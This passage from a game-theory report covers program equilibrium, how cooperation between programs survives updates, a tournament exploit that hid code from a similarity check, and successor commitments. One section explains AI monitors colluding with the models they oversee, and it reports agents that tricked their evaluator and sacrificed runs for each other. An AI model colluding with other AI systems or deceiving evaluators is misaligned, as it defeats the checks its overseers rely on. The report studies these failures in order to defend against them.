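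The timing of the check matters too. Capraro and Halpern use their model to explain an older experiment, in which 63% of people defected when they didn't know the other player's choice and 90% defected when they knew it. Once the other player has chosen, a defector faces no penalty for being noticed. By the same reasoning, an acceptance rule deters hostile updates only if the user can still refuse to cooperate after running the check.

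### Acting on a belief about the counterpart

A catch rate between 0 and 1 implies that the user can see only part of the counterpart's program. Philosophers have discussed such partial visibility for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes David Gauthier's idea of a transparent player, whose intentions are completely visible to others, and suggests that people are at least "translucent", since others can often predict what they will do. Proof-based programs such as FairBot need full transparency, and Cooper and colleagues doubted that even with it such programs could prove much about a large neural network.

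Duclaux and colleagues built a model for the cases in between. Each program receives a belief about its counterpart instead of the counterpart's code. The belief is a list of programs the counterpart might be, with a probability for each. A transparency map determines which belief the program receives for each possible counterpart. Under full transparency, the belief gives probability 1 to the true program. With no transparency, the program receives the same belief for every counterpart.

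The program then works out which candidates on the list it would cooperate with and adds up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, called the caution parameter. Suppose a FairBot assigns probability 0.7 to its opponent being another FairBot, 0.2 to its being a program that always cooperates, and 0.1 to its being DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.9. It therefore cooperates if α is 0.8 but defects if α is 0.95.

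The break-even share is a rough guide to setting α. If the belief is accurate and every other candidate defects, cooperating is worthwhile when the cooperative total is at least 1/3 with the standard payoffs, or 11/13 (about 85%) with S = −10. But this calculation treats the share of defectors as fixed, so it doesn't protect against someone who writes a program to produce a favourable belief.

### Why FairBot becomes exploitable

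A FairBot that reads its counterpart's exact code never cooperates with a defector, because its proof is about the program it is facing.

In the belief-based version, the proofs are still correct, but they are about the candidates on the list. If the belief is 90% FairBot and 10% DefectBot, a program with α = 0.8 will cooperate. If that belief is accurate, the program will face DefectBot 10% of the time and get 0 in those games. If the belief is inaccurate, this could happen more often. In general, when the belief is accurate and the caution level is α, the risk of meeting a candidate that fails the test is at most 1 − α. At α = 0.8 and the standard payoffs, that part of the exploitability is at most 0.2 points per accepted game.

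The guarantee has another gap. FairBot proves that a candidate would cooperate if it knew for certain that it was facing FairBot, but the real counterpart may be unsure whom it is facing and may defect as a result. So FairBot can get 0 even when it has correctly identified its counterpart. Raising α reduces the risk from misidentification but doesn't close this gap.

### Changes that the counterpart cannot see

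Duclaux and colleagues also worked out when partial information is useless. They say a player has undetectable deviations if they can always change what their program does without changing what the counterpart observes. This means that for any program the player might submit, any belief it might receive, and either action, there is another program that takes that action on that belief and looks the same to the counterpart as the original.

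They proved that if both sides have undetectable deviations, the program game's pure equilibria give exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the ordinary game. "Pure" means that each side picks one program instead of choosing at random among several. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. The argument is short:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and both cooperate.
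2. The first side has a replacement program that looks the same to the second side but defects.
3. If the first side submits the replacement, the second side's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates.
4. The first side now gets 4 instead of 3. It gained by replacing only its own program, so the original pair wasn't an equilibrium.

The same argument rules out any other outcome in which a side could gain by changing only its own action. Two programs that always defect remain an equilibrium, because neither reacts to what it observes.

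These four steps use only the first side's undetectable deviations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides will therefore defect in any pure equilibrium even if only one side has such deviations. That side will defect, and so will the other, because it could always submit DefectBot and get at least 1 instead of 0.

This is a useful test for a tolerant acceptance rule. An undetectable hostile update has a catch rate of zero, below the required one third. Someone could hide such an update in any difference the rule ignores, unless changes there can't affect the program's action. Ignoring comments is therefore safe, at least if the program never reads its own source, but ignoring a configuration file is unsafe if a setting in it can turn cooperation into defection. Rules based on test inputs leave a similar gap, which Duclaux and colleagues connect with AI systems that can tell an evaluation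 from the real interaction.

Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments to find out how much transparency is enough to make cooperation possible, since the theorem doesn't imply that being able to detect some hostile updates is enough.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

They used a library of eight programs, including FairBot, CUPOD, DefectBot and CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Another was TitForTatBot, which runs its counterpart against CooperateBot and copies the result. The payoffs are the standard ones minus 1, which doesn't change the incentives.

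They first gave every program full transparency and computed all the equilibria, including those in which players choose at random. The equilibria fell into three groups, with mutual cooperation happening always, never, or with probability 11/18 (about 61%). FairBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chose it at least one time in nine.

An equilibrium might exist without anyone reaching it, so they also simulated populations of programs. In these simulations, called replicator dynamics, a program becomes more common when it earns more than the average. They started 1,000 populations with random proportions of the eight programs, and all ended in full cooperation. FairBot survived in every one, with a final share between 15% and 100%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived in 955 of them.

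Adding two programs that each cooperate with everything except one target weakened the result slightly, and 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. One of the programs defects only against FairBot. It cooperates even with DefectBot, so DefectBot gets 4 from it while FairBot gets 1.

They then reduced transparency by giving each program a belief that assigned more probability to programs similar to its real counterpart. One version measured similarity by behaviour, counting how many programs in the library the two would treat differently. The other measured it by syntax, counting the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's. The transparency level t is the average share of the uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a level of 0.48 is like getting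 the answers to about 1.4 of them.

The table shows the lowest transparency level at which a fully cooperative equilibrium existed.

| Caution α | Behaviour | Syntax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With α = 0.8 and the behavioural signal, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection. At t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of the behavioural signal, where they cycled endlessly and cooperated about 20% of the time.

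More cautious programs need to observe more before they can cooperate. At α = 1 they need to observe everything, because any vaguer belief leaves some probability on DefectBot. A developer can also start from what the programs can observe and use the table to find which caution levels allow cooperation. With a behavioural signal at t = 0.5, a caution level of 0.8 allows full cooperation, but 0.9 doesn't. An update that makes a program harder to inspect can therefore end cooperation even if the program's behaviour stays the same.

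A developer shouldn't copy these thresholds into a real system, because they depend on eight hand-picked programs that Duclaux and colleagues treated as equally likely. None of the eight was written to imitate another. Changing the one "cooperate" in FairBot's code to "defect" would produce a program that always defects but has almost the same syntax as FairBot. The syntactic measure also ignores search budgets, so it would miss an update that cut a FairBot's budget too far.

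Some results also depend on an unsettled question about proof length, which affects FairBot's outcome against two other programs. The figures above assume one answer. With the other answer and full transparency, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation. With partial transparency, cooperation was still possible when t was high, but the more cautious programs could also cooperate in some separate ranges of low t. Duclaux and colleagues therefore don't claim a single threshold in that case.

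### When cooperation is collusion

Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about preventing cooperation, which the discussion so far has treated as the goal. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system checking another. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other, and in other schemes one model monitors another's work. If the two systems cooperate in pursuit of their own aims, the check fails. When each would gain by reporting the other, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation is collusion against the people overseeing them.

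Reports on the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 are cited as a real example of AI systems working together in this way. The agents collaborated to trick the system evaluating them, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Under ordinary game theory, ending its own run looks irrational for an agent.

In this setting, the table of thresholds shows how much two AI systems can learn about each other before collusion becomes stable. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers of safety methods should control that information. Their theorem also suggests a way to use updates against collusion. If an overseer can replace a monitor with a version that reports the monitored model but looks the same to it, the model can't make its cooperation depend on what the monitor will do. Version-tolerant matching and the other remedies would instead help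 the models keep trusting each other after an update. Before trying to preserve cooperation between two programs, a developer therefore needs to know whether the people overseeing them want them to cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues expect advanced language models to collude more as they learn more about each other, but haven't tested this. They note that much work remains to connect their short programs to large neural networks.

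## Matching programs so that harmless changes pass

The most direct way to maintain cooperation through an update is to compare less of the counterpart's code. CliqueBot compares every character. A looser rule could ignore comments, accept a few named versions, check only the code that picks the action, or accept any program that is similar enough. Each rule lets through different harmless updates, but could also let through different hostile ones.

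| Acceptance rule | Updates that pass | Where a hostile update can hide | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | None | Files outside the comparison, such as settings | Both sides drop to 1 after any update |
| Identical after tidying layout and names | New comments, spacing and names | Text that the comparison and the computer read differently | Nothing shows until the defection |
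| List of approved versions | Any version on the list | Flaws that the reviewer missed | One side gets 0 and the other 4 if their lists disagree |
| Identical decision core | Any change outside the core | Outside code that overrides the core | Often not visible in the user's own games |
| Similarity below a threshold | Changes that the measure counts as small | Changes that the measure misses, and unused tolerance | Cooperation becomes less frequent |

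### Comparing a tidied copy of the code

Many harmless edits change only a program's layout, comments or variable names. A program can ignore these edits by tidying both texts before comparing them. It deletes comments, lays out the code in one standard way, and renames the variables v1, v2 and so on in order of appearance.

```
if tidy(counterpart's code) == tidy(my own code):
    cooperate
else:
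    defect
```

This rule is as safe as CliqueBot if two programs with the same tidied code always act the same way.

The rule still rejects every bug fix, as well as any program that makes the same test with its two branches in the opposite order. It also has to be in place before it is needed, and introducing it takes one coordinated update, because an old CliqueBot that compares raw text will reject the first version that contains the tidying step.

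Renaming a function can change what a Python program does if the program looks up that function using a name stored as text. The tidying step should reject programs that use features like this. A more serious danger is that the tidying step and the computer may interpret the same text differently, so two programs could match in the comparison but behave differently when they run.

### Lists of approved versions

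A list of approved programs can allow changes that no text comparison would, such as a move from CliqueBot to FairBot, because someone has examined the new version. If that person misses a flaw, the list will allow the flawed version too.

Lists cause trouble when they are part of the code that programs compare. Suppose program A lists the exact text of program B, and B lists the exact text of A. B's developer releases B′, and A's developer adds B′ to A's list. This changes A's text, so A no longer matches the entry in B′'s list. Adding the new A to that list changes B′, so B′ no longer matches the entry in A's list, and A has to be updated again.

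The developers could keep the lists in separate files and leave them out of the comparison. But then a hostile version could pass with an empty list, which would make it defect against everyone. It is safer for both sides to read one shared list that neither can change alone.

Separate lists can also disagree. If a new version lists the old one but the old one doesn't list the new one, the new version cooperates and gets 0 while the old one defects and gets 4. The loss falls on the updated side, so its developer should notice quickly. Someone also has to remove versions with known flaws from the lists, or an attacker can go back to one that is still listed.

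### Comparing only the code that decides

Howard's idea is to compare only the decision core, the subroutine that plays the game. This is safe only if the rest of the program can't affect whether the core runs, what information it receives, or what happens to its answer. Otherwise, a hostile program could run the approved core, get the answer "cooperate", and defect anyway.

Players tried a rule of this kind in a tournament on the forum LessWrong. The organiser, a user called lsusr, set out the rules in *The Darwin Game* (2020). Programs met in pairs for at least 100 turns and could read each other's source code. On each turn, both chose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number. Otherwise, neither scored. Two cooperating programs could average 2.5 each by alternating between 2 and 3. After each round, a program's share of all the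 points became its share of the population, so small advantages grew.

In an earlier version of the game, played by a university class, programs couldn't read each other's code. One group agreed to open with 2, 0, 2 as a signal, cooperate with anyone who sent it, and attack everyone else. Three members sent the signal but also cooperated with outsiders, and they soon outgrew the loyal members.

In 2020, a player called Vanilla_cabs hoped to prevent this by having programs check each other's code. The members of the "Clone Army" would share most of their code, and their CloneBots would cooperate with each other until round 90. After that, each member could have their bot play however they liked, using private instructions in a section called the payload.

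When a CloneBot checked its opponent, it compared everything before the payload. It ignored the payload's contents, as long as every line there began with at least eight spaces. In Python, indentation determines which block a line belongs to, so this requirement was meant to keep the private code inside the payload.

Ten players pledged to join, and eight of them submitted clones. Another, called Multicore, found a way to cheat. CloneBot's check split code into lines with a Python function that treats an obscure character, the group separator, as the end of a line, but Python doesn't do this when it runs a program. Multicore replaced the line breaks in part of the shared code with group separators, starting at a comment. The check still found the expected lines, but Python read them as one long comment, skipped them, and ran Multicore's private code instead. Finding this trick took Multicore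 more than eight hours.

Multicore's program, EarlyBirdMimicBot, won the official tournament, according to the organiser's results in *The Darwin Game*. None of the clones survived to round 90. So a member did successfully abuse the part of the code that the check ignored.

EarlyBirdMimicBot cooperated with the clones it met, so it was not a hostile update in the strict sense. It gained its advantage by continuing to cooperate with outsiders, although the clones had agreed to become more aggressive towards them. A clone couldn't have discovered this from its own games. FairBot's test would have missed it too, because FairBot checks only how a counterpart will act towards FairBot. Users who care how a counterpart treats third parties need a rule that covers this.

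The exploit contributed to the win, but Multicore had also persuaded two other players to submit programs designed to help. Results also varied between runs. In an unofficial run reported in *The Darwin Game*, EarlyBirdMimicBot took the lead "off the backs of the Clone Army". In another, with a faulty game engine, a clone won and EarlyBirdMimicBot died out.

Two other members put matching passwords in their payloads so that their programs could keep cooperating with each other after round 90. A third said in a comment on *The Darwin Game* that they had planned to use their payload to sabotage programs that simulated their own. The agreement allowed all of this, and none of it ran in the official game, but the check would have passed these payloads whatever they contained.

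Vanilla_cabs had expected some cheating. They kept the code private and left an obvious weakness in it, planning to trust any member who reported it, but only one did. A member had suggested another safeguard, forcing each payload onto a single line, but the group didn't adopt it.

A more general fix is to run the tidied code instead of the original. CloneBot's check turned group separators into ordinary line breaks before comparing the code. If the tournament had run that tidied version, EarlyBirdMimicBot would have played as a normal clone. The members couldn't arrange this, because the organiser's computer ran the files as submitted.

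### Measuring how different two programs are

The rules so far all give a yes-or-no answer. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and his co-authors studied programs that receive a number instead. They call the set-up a "diff meta game", or difference game:

1. Each side submits a policy, which is a rule for turning a number into an action.
2. Each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are. The number may include random noise, so the two sides may receive different values.
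3. Each policy chooses an action using only that number.
4. Both sides get the payoffs for those actions.

A trusted third party could supply the programs' similarity score. The programs might also infer their similarity from other evidence, such as the fact that the same code base produced both.

A threshold policy cooperates if the measured difference is at most some threshold τ and defects otherwise. In the paper's main example, the two sides can submit only policies of this type, and the measured difference is

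|τ₁ − τ₂| + Z,

where Z is noise drawn separately for each side. Suppose the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, and the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75. The gap between them is 0.25. The first side cooperates if 0.25 + Z is at most 0.5, which happens 25% of the time. The second cooperates 50% of the time.

With the standard payoffs, a side that cooperates with probability p gets 1 − p + 3q on average when the other side cooperates with probability q. In this example, the first side gets 2.25 and the second gets 1.25.

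Proposition 1 of the paper gives every equilibrium of this example in which each side picks a single threshold. Either both thresholds are 0 or lower, so both sides always defect, or both are the same number above 0 and at most 1. If both are 1, both sides always cooperate. The result holds whenever cooperating gives the other side at least twice what the cooperator gives up. The standard payoffs meet this condition because the other side gains three times what the cooperator gives up.

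To see why nobody gains by lowering their threshold, suppose both are 1 and one side lowers its own to 0.9:

- That side now has a lower threshold and also receives a larger difference, so its probability of cooperating falls by 0.2, to 80%.
- The other side receives a larger difference but has the same threshold, so its probability falls by only 0.1, to 90%.
- The first side saves 0.2 points by cooperating less and loses 0.3 because the other side does too. Its payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

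The amount of noise doesn't matter in itself, because both sides can scale their thresholds to match. But full cooperation requires the noise to have a maximum size. Bell-shaped noise has none, so only a program that ignored the measurement would cooperate every time, and a counterpart would gain by defecting against it. If cooperating gives the other side exactly twice what the cooperator gives up, the paper's results imply that two sides facing bell-shaped noise can cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium. With the standard payoffs, the limit rises to about 96%, according to a new numerical calculation not in the paper.

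### How much tolerance a cheat can use

The paper doesn't discuss updates, but its example can be extended to them with new figures. Suppose both thresholds are 1, and one side releases a harmless update that changes code other than its threshold. This raises the measured difference by 0.2, an amount this report calls drift. Each side now cooperates only if 0.2 + Z is at most 1, which happens 80% of the time. Each gets 1 − 0.8 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.6 points on average. Each therefore loses 0.4 points, whereas each of two CliqueBots would lose 2.

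If both sides raise their thresholds to 1.2, they always cooperate and get 3 again. They have to do this together, because the measure also compares the thresholds. If only one side raises its threshold, the measured difference grows by another 0.2. That side then cooperates 80% of the time and the other side 60%. The side that raised its threshold gets 2, which is less than if it had left the threshold alone, and the other side gets 2.8.

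Raising the thresholds is risky if there is no drift. Suppose both are 1.2, the programs are otherwise identical, and the counterpart lowers its threshold to 1.0. The measured difference is then between 0.2 and 1.2, so the program that kept its threshold at 1.2 still cooperates every time, while the counterpart cooperates only 80% of the time. The counterpart gets 3.2 and the other program gets 2.4. According to the proof of Proposition 1, 1.0 is the counterpart's best reply to any threshold above 1.

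If the programs differ by a harmless drift of 0.2, the same trick fails. The measured difference is between 0.4 and 1.4, so the tolerant side cooperates only 80% of the time and the counterpart 60%. The counterpart gets 2.8, less than the 3 it would get by leaving its threshold alone.

The table gives the payoffs for several amounts of drift. In the last column, the counterpart chooses the threshold that gives it the highest payoff, and the tolerant side's payoff is listed first.

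| Drift | Both thresholds 1.0 | Both thresholds 1.2 | 1.2 against the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2.4, 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.8, 2.8 | 3, 3 | 2.7, 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.6, 2.6 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.4, 2.4 | 2.8, 2.8 | 2.8, 2.8 |

So the counterpart can exploit slack only where honest drift doesn't use it up. The unused slack, u, is the threshold minus both the drift and the largest possible noise. When u is between 0 and 1, the counterpart can get 3 + u, and the tolerant side then gets 3 − 3u. The tolerant side would do better by refusing to cooperate at all only if u were above 2/3.

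A developer can estimate the drift by measuring past updates that turned out to be harmless, and set the threshold to cover it. The developer should lower the threshold again once both sides have installed the new version, because the drift is then gone and the slack becomes exploitable. A counterpart can also remove the drift by rewriting its code to resemble the other side's more closely, and then lower its threshold and collect the extra payoff.

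### What the measure has to cover

In the example, every policy cooperates when the measured difference is small, and only the threshold varies. A real update could keep the threshold and change the action from "cooperate" to "defect". A measure that compares only thresholds would show a difference of zero, and the updated side would get a payoff of 4. Because this deviation is undetectable, cooperation cannot occur in equilibrium, however low the threshold is.

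An attacker might also tamper with the measurement. An appendix to the paper covers players who can sometimes fake a difference of zero. Suppose a user's threshold is 1 and an attacker lowers theirs to 0.5. Without faking, the attacker never cooperates but still passes half the time, for an average payoff of 2.5. If the attacker can also fake a zero with probability q, the average rises to 2.5 + 1.5q, which is more than 3 if q is above 1/3. When q is exactly 1/3, the user catches one attack in three, the minimum catch rate calculated earlier.

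The choice of measure also affects which outcomes are possible. Oesterheld and his co-authors proved a folk theorem, the name game theorists give to results showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. For any outcome that gives each player at least what the other can hold them down to (1 point in the Prisoner's Dilemma), some measure makes it an equilibrium. The proof chooses one policy for each side and uses a measure with only two values:

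- If both sides submit the chosen policies, the measure is 0 and each plays its part in the outcome.
- If either side submits anything else, the measure is 1 and the chosen policies punish the other side as hard as they can.

This works like CliqueBot, except that the comparison happens in the measure instead of in the programs. It can support lopsided outcomes, such as one side always cooperating while the other cooperates two-thirds of the time, for payoffs of 2 and 3.33 respectively. Whoever designs the measure therefore has a lot of power over who benefits.

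A second theorem gives conditions that rule out such outcomes. The measure must treat both sides alike, and no program may appear more similar to a given program than an exact copy does. A program must also be able to appear as different as possible whatever action it takes. Under these conditions, in a symmetric game whose payoffs add up as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides get the same payoff in any equilibrium if no other equilibrium makes one side better off without making the other worse off. Otherwise the side with less could gain by copying the other side's policy. Developers can test the condition about copies by measuring each version against a copy of itself as well as against other versions.

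### Networks that learn to cooperate with similar networks

Oesterheld and his co-authors also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a harder Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating and defecting are complicated functions that a network has to imitate. Each network received −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both defected. They measured the difference between two networks as the average distance between their outputs on random inputs, plus noise.

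The two networks took turns training to do better against each other's current version, so each turn resembled a self-interested update. When the networks started out random, they generally ended in mutual defection. Their average payoff over 26 runs was −5.26.

The researchers then added a pretraining stage, in which each network learned to do well both against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. After this, 26 of 28 runs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

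The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but quickly became less cooperative when they trained against each other. Developers who let both sides retrain in their own interest should expect a similar loss, although the evidence comes from one artificial game. The researchers also suspect that their method can make networks too tolerant. A network that has learned to tell copies from random networks may do badly against one trained to exploit it.

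Refactoring doesn't affect a measure based on outputs, but averaging can hide a large change on a few inputs. If real counterparts nearly always produce a small measured difference, a hostile network could defect only when that difference is small and match the old version everywhere else. The test inputs therefore need to concentrate on the situations the programs will meet in use.

Comparing outputs also means running the counterpart's code, which can be dangerous. In *The Darwin Game*, a program called MeasureBot attacked opponents that simulated it. From inside the simulation, it replaced the opponent's function for choosing moves with one that always played 0. A program that tests its counterpart by running it should isolate the counterpart's code from its own.

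### Small changes to a program's parameters

Retraining a neural network may change millions of numbers slightly. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, studied a much simpler program of this type, in which each side chooses one number, x, between −B and B. The probability that side 1 cooperates is

σ(x₁ + γx₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The coupling γ measures how strongly each program responds to the other side's number, and at γ = 0 neither responds.

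The paper doesn't cover updates, but its formula implies that a small change in x has a small effect, whereas CliqueBot switches to defection after one changed character. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so changing x₁ by 0.1 changes side 1's probability of cooperating by at most 2.5 percentage points, and side 2's by at most γ times as much.

Changing γ can have a larger effect over time. Todorov and colleagues worked out which way the numbers move when each side repeatedly adjusts its own x to increase its own payoff. Starting near zero, the two sides move towards cooperation if γ is above

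(T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S),

which is 1/3 for the standard payoffs. An update that lowers γ from 0.35 to 0.30 would hardly change behaviour at first, but later training from that starting point would lead towards defection.

Even when γ is above 1/3, a large change in x can pay off for the side that makes it. With B = 3 and γ = 0.5, if both sides choose x = 3, each cooperates 99% of the time and gets 2.98. If one side switches to −3, it cooperates 18% of the time while the other still cooperates 82% of the time. The side that switched gets 3.27 and the other gets 0.73. If γ is 1.5, the side that switches gets only 0.73. These payoffs were calculated for this report, but Todorov and colleagues also give an example in which a weak coupling fails to make cooperation an equilibrium. A developer therefore needs to limit the total change since the last agreed version as well as the size of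 each update.

In another experiment, the programs also learned how strongly to respond to each other, a setting called coupling. Programs that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached cooperation, while those that started with none did not reliably reach it. If this result carries over to larger systems, it is a reason to start retraining from the existing network instead of from scratch.

The model assumes that each side can see all of the other's parameters and that a given set of parameters always produces the same behaviour. An update that changes a network's architecture breaks the second assumption, because the same parameters may then produce different actions. So comparing parameters is useful only between versions with the same architecture.

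## Writing commitments that later versions must keep

Version-tolerant matching requires the counterpart's side to judge every new version of a program. A successor commitment moves part of that checking into the outgoing version. If version 1 contains a test that version 2 must pass, and version 2 contains one for version 3, a user who has examined only version 1 may be able to rely on all of them. Whether this is safe depends on the test. Some obvious tests reject nearly every update, and one that looks sensible accepts them all.

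### The chocolate model

A forum user called cousin_it proposed a simple model for comparing such tests in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017). Someone asks a program X one of two questions:

- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program, Y. Do you accept it as your successor?

A program X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. Any other program is a loser. Chocolate stands for the promise that later versions must keep, such as cooperating with a certain counterpart. To set aside limits on computing power, the model lets X consult an oracle that correctly reports whether Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves a given statement.

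The first five rules below come from the post. Its author added the sixth in a comment and credited it to "Wei". Programs that follow these rules all say yes to chocolate and differ only in which successors they accept. The entries in the last column are new.

| Rule | X accepts Y if | Accepts its own code | Accepts losers | A successor can accept programs that X refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | No | No | X has no successors |
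| 2 | Y's code is identical to X's | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | PA proves that Y is a winner | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" | Yes | Yes, all of them | X refuses nothing |
| 5 | PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | PA proves that Y says yes and accepts only programs that X accepts | Yes | No | No |

Rule 1 is safe but allows no updates. Rule 2 applies CliqueBot's test to successors, so a successor with one extra space in its source code fails.

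A program X that follows Rule 3 refuses an exact copy of itself. The rule looks like the natural choice because it allows any change that someone can prove safe, but PA can't prove that the copy is safe. To prove that X is a winner, PA would have to prove, for every Y, that if there is a proof that Y is a winner, then Y is a winner. If Y says no to chocolate, PA can prove that Y is a loser, so it would also have to prove that there is no proof that Y is a winner. That would amount to proving its own consistency, because an inconsistent system proves everything. PA can't do this, so the oracle reports that there is no proof and X refuses the copy.

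A rule 3 program can still hand over to a rule 2 program, since PA easily proves that a program accepting only copies of itself is a winner. But nobody could then update the replacement.

### Why rule 4 accepts every loser

Rule 4 tries to avoid this problem by asking for less. X doesn't need a proof that Y is a winner, only a proof that Y is a winner if X is. X therefore accepts its own code, since "if X is a winner, then X is a winner" is trivially true. Unfortunately, X also accepts everything else. The post attributes this to Löb's theorem without giving the proof, which is short. Let p be the statement "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". PA proves each of these lines:

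1. If X is a winner and accepts Y, then Y is a winner. This is part of the definition of a winner.
2. X accepts Y if there is a proof of p. This comes from X's code.
3. If there is a proof of p, then p is true. This combines lines 1 and 2.
4. p. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 3.

So p has a proof, and X accepts Y. The argument uses no facts about Y, so it also works for a program that says no to chocolate. The proofs that X finds are all correct. A program that accepts losers is itself a loser, so the condition "if X is a winner" is false, and anything follows from a false condition.

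The circular reasoning that lets two FairBots cooperate is harmful here. When a rule 4 program finds its proof, it becomes a loser, which makes the proof's conclusion true.

### Why rule 5 is safe

Rule 5 is based on the number of steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it rejects chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that rejects chocolate, and so on. The author clarified that these steps are links in the chain of successors, after a reader took them to be steps of computation. Under the reader's interpretation, Y could run X until it finished, then reject chocolate, and still pass because it would lose later than X.

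Call a program safe to depth n if it can't lose in n steps or fewer. X accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, Y is safe to depth n if X is. The proof that X is a winner goes one depth at a time:

1. X says yes to chocolate, so it is safe to depth 1.
2. Suppose X is safe to depth n, and take any Y that it accepts. PA has proved that Y is then safe to depth n too. If what PA proves is true, Y really is safe to depth n.
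3. This holds for every program that X accepts, so X is safe to depth n + 1.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 shows that X is safe to every depth.

The argument that broke rule 4 doesn't work here. If X accepts Y and is safe to depth n + 1, it follows only that Y is safe to depth n. To apply Löb's theorem, we would need Y to be safe to depth n + 1 too.

Rule 5 accepts X's own code and any program that PA proves to be a winner. It also accepts a rewritten version of X that applies rule 5 with its own new code in place of X's. By Löb's theorem, the two versions are safe to the same depths, because a proof that they are would lead both to accept exactly the same programs, which would make them safe to the same depths.

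The second step assumes that whatever PA proves is true. PA can't prove this about itself, so the developer has to believe it on other grounds, as most mathematicians do.

### Why rule 6 can never accept more

Rule 6 is also safe. X would have accepted any successor that Y accepts, so that successor says yes to chocolate too. But the set of acceptable successors can only stay the same or shrink from one version to the next.

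The author of the post found a program that rule 5 accepts and rule 6 refuses, but left it as a puzzle for readers. Here is one that works:

- Program Z asks the oracle whether PA proves 0 = 1. It says yes to chocolate only if the answer is no, and it accepts no successors.
- Program Y always says yes to chocolate. It asks the oracle the same question, and if the answer is no, it accepts Z and nothing else.

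PA is consistent, so Z outputs yes. But PA can't prove this, so rules 5 and 6 both refuse Z. PA can prove that Y is a winner, because Y accepts Z only after getting the answer that makes Z output yes. Rule 5 therefore accepts Y, and Y accepts Z, so two updates reach a program that one update couldn't. Rule 6 refuses Y, because Y accepts a program that X refuses.

This matters if researchers later find a better way to cooperate. If version 1 follows rule 6 and can't prove that the new method keeps the promise, no later version can adopt it. A later version with a much better test wouldn't help, because version 1's rule would have kept that version out of the chain.

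### The Löbian obstacle

Rule 3's refusal of its own code is a small case of what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 manuscript. They studied tiling agents, which approve successors like themselves generation after generation, like identical tiles covering a floor. Each agent acts only after proving that the action serves its goal. It can prove that a successor built the same way will act only on proofs. To conclude that the successor's actions serve the goal, it also needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it can establish this only for statements it can already prove itself. The agent can therefore check each of the successor's proofs itself, which defeats the purpose of delegating, or choose a successor with a weaker proof system, in which case little of the proof system would be left after enough generations.

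Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that agents that trust their successors without a reason can put off a task forever, because a later version can always do it. A commitment has the same flaw if each version promises only that some later version will cooperate, since no version ever has to cooperate itself. The chocolate model avoids this by requiring every version to say yes itself.

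*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) repairs rule 3 with a small change. A program is defined as good if it says yes to chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good. A program that accepts exactly the provably good programs then satisfies the definition almost by default, so it can accept itself. It also accepts the original rule 3 program. One reader worried that separately written versions would reject each other, but withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes the versions provably equivalent. Payor still calls the fix brittle, because the repaired program refuses one that looks for a proof that a safety proof exists instead of the safety proof itself.

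Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, changes what an agent needs to know before it acts. Suppose a machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same system and reports when it has proved that an action is permitted. The machine knows from the report that the statement is provable, but it can't conclude that the statement is true without checking the proof line by line. Weaver adds the notion of a statement being "assertible", which roughly means having a perfect justification. The system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, although it can't prove that they are all true. Weaver lets the machine act if it can prove that the statement is assertible, even if it hasn't proved the statement itself, so it can rely on the assistant's report.

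Delegating actions is much harder, because the machine has to approve every judgement its successor might make. One of Weaver's suggestions is to restrict which parts of its own code the machine may rewrite. For successors that act freely, he offers only a construction in which each generation uses up one unit of a quantity that has no definite value and so never runs out. He doubts that the problem, as currently posed, has a standard solution.

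*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that weigh probabilities instead of looking for proofs, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them. It defines one version of an agent as trusting another if the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second, given the chance. The paper's first theorem concerns an agent that chooses all its responses in advance, as a single plan. Such an agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because some other plan produces the same behaviour without the modification and is worth just as much.

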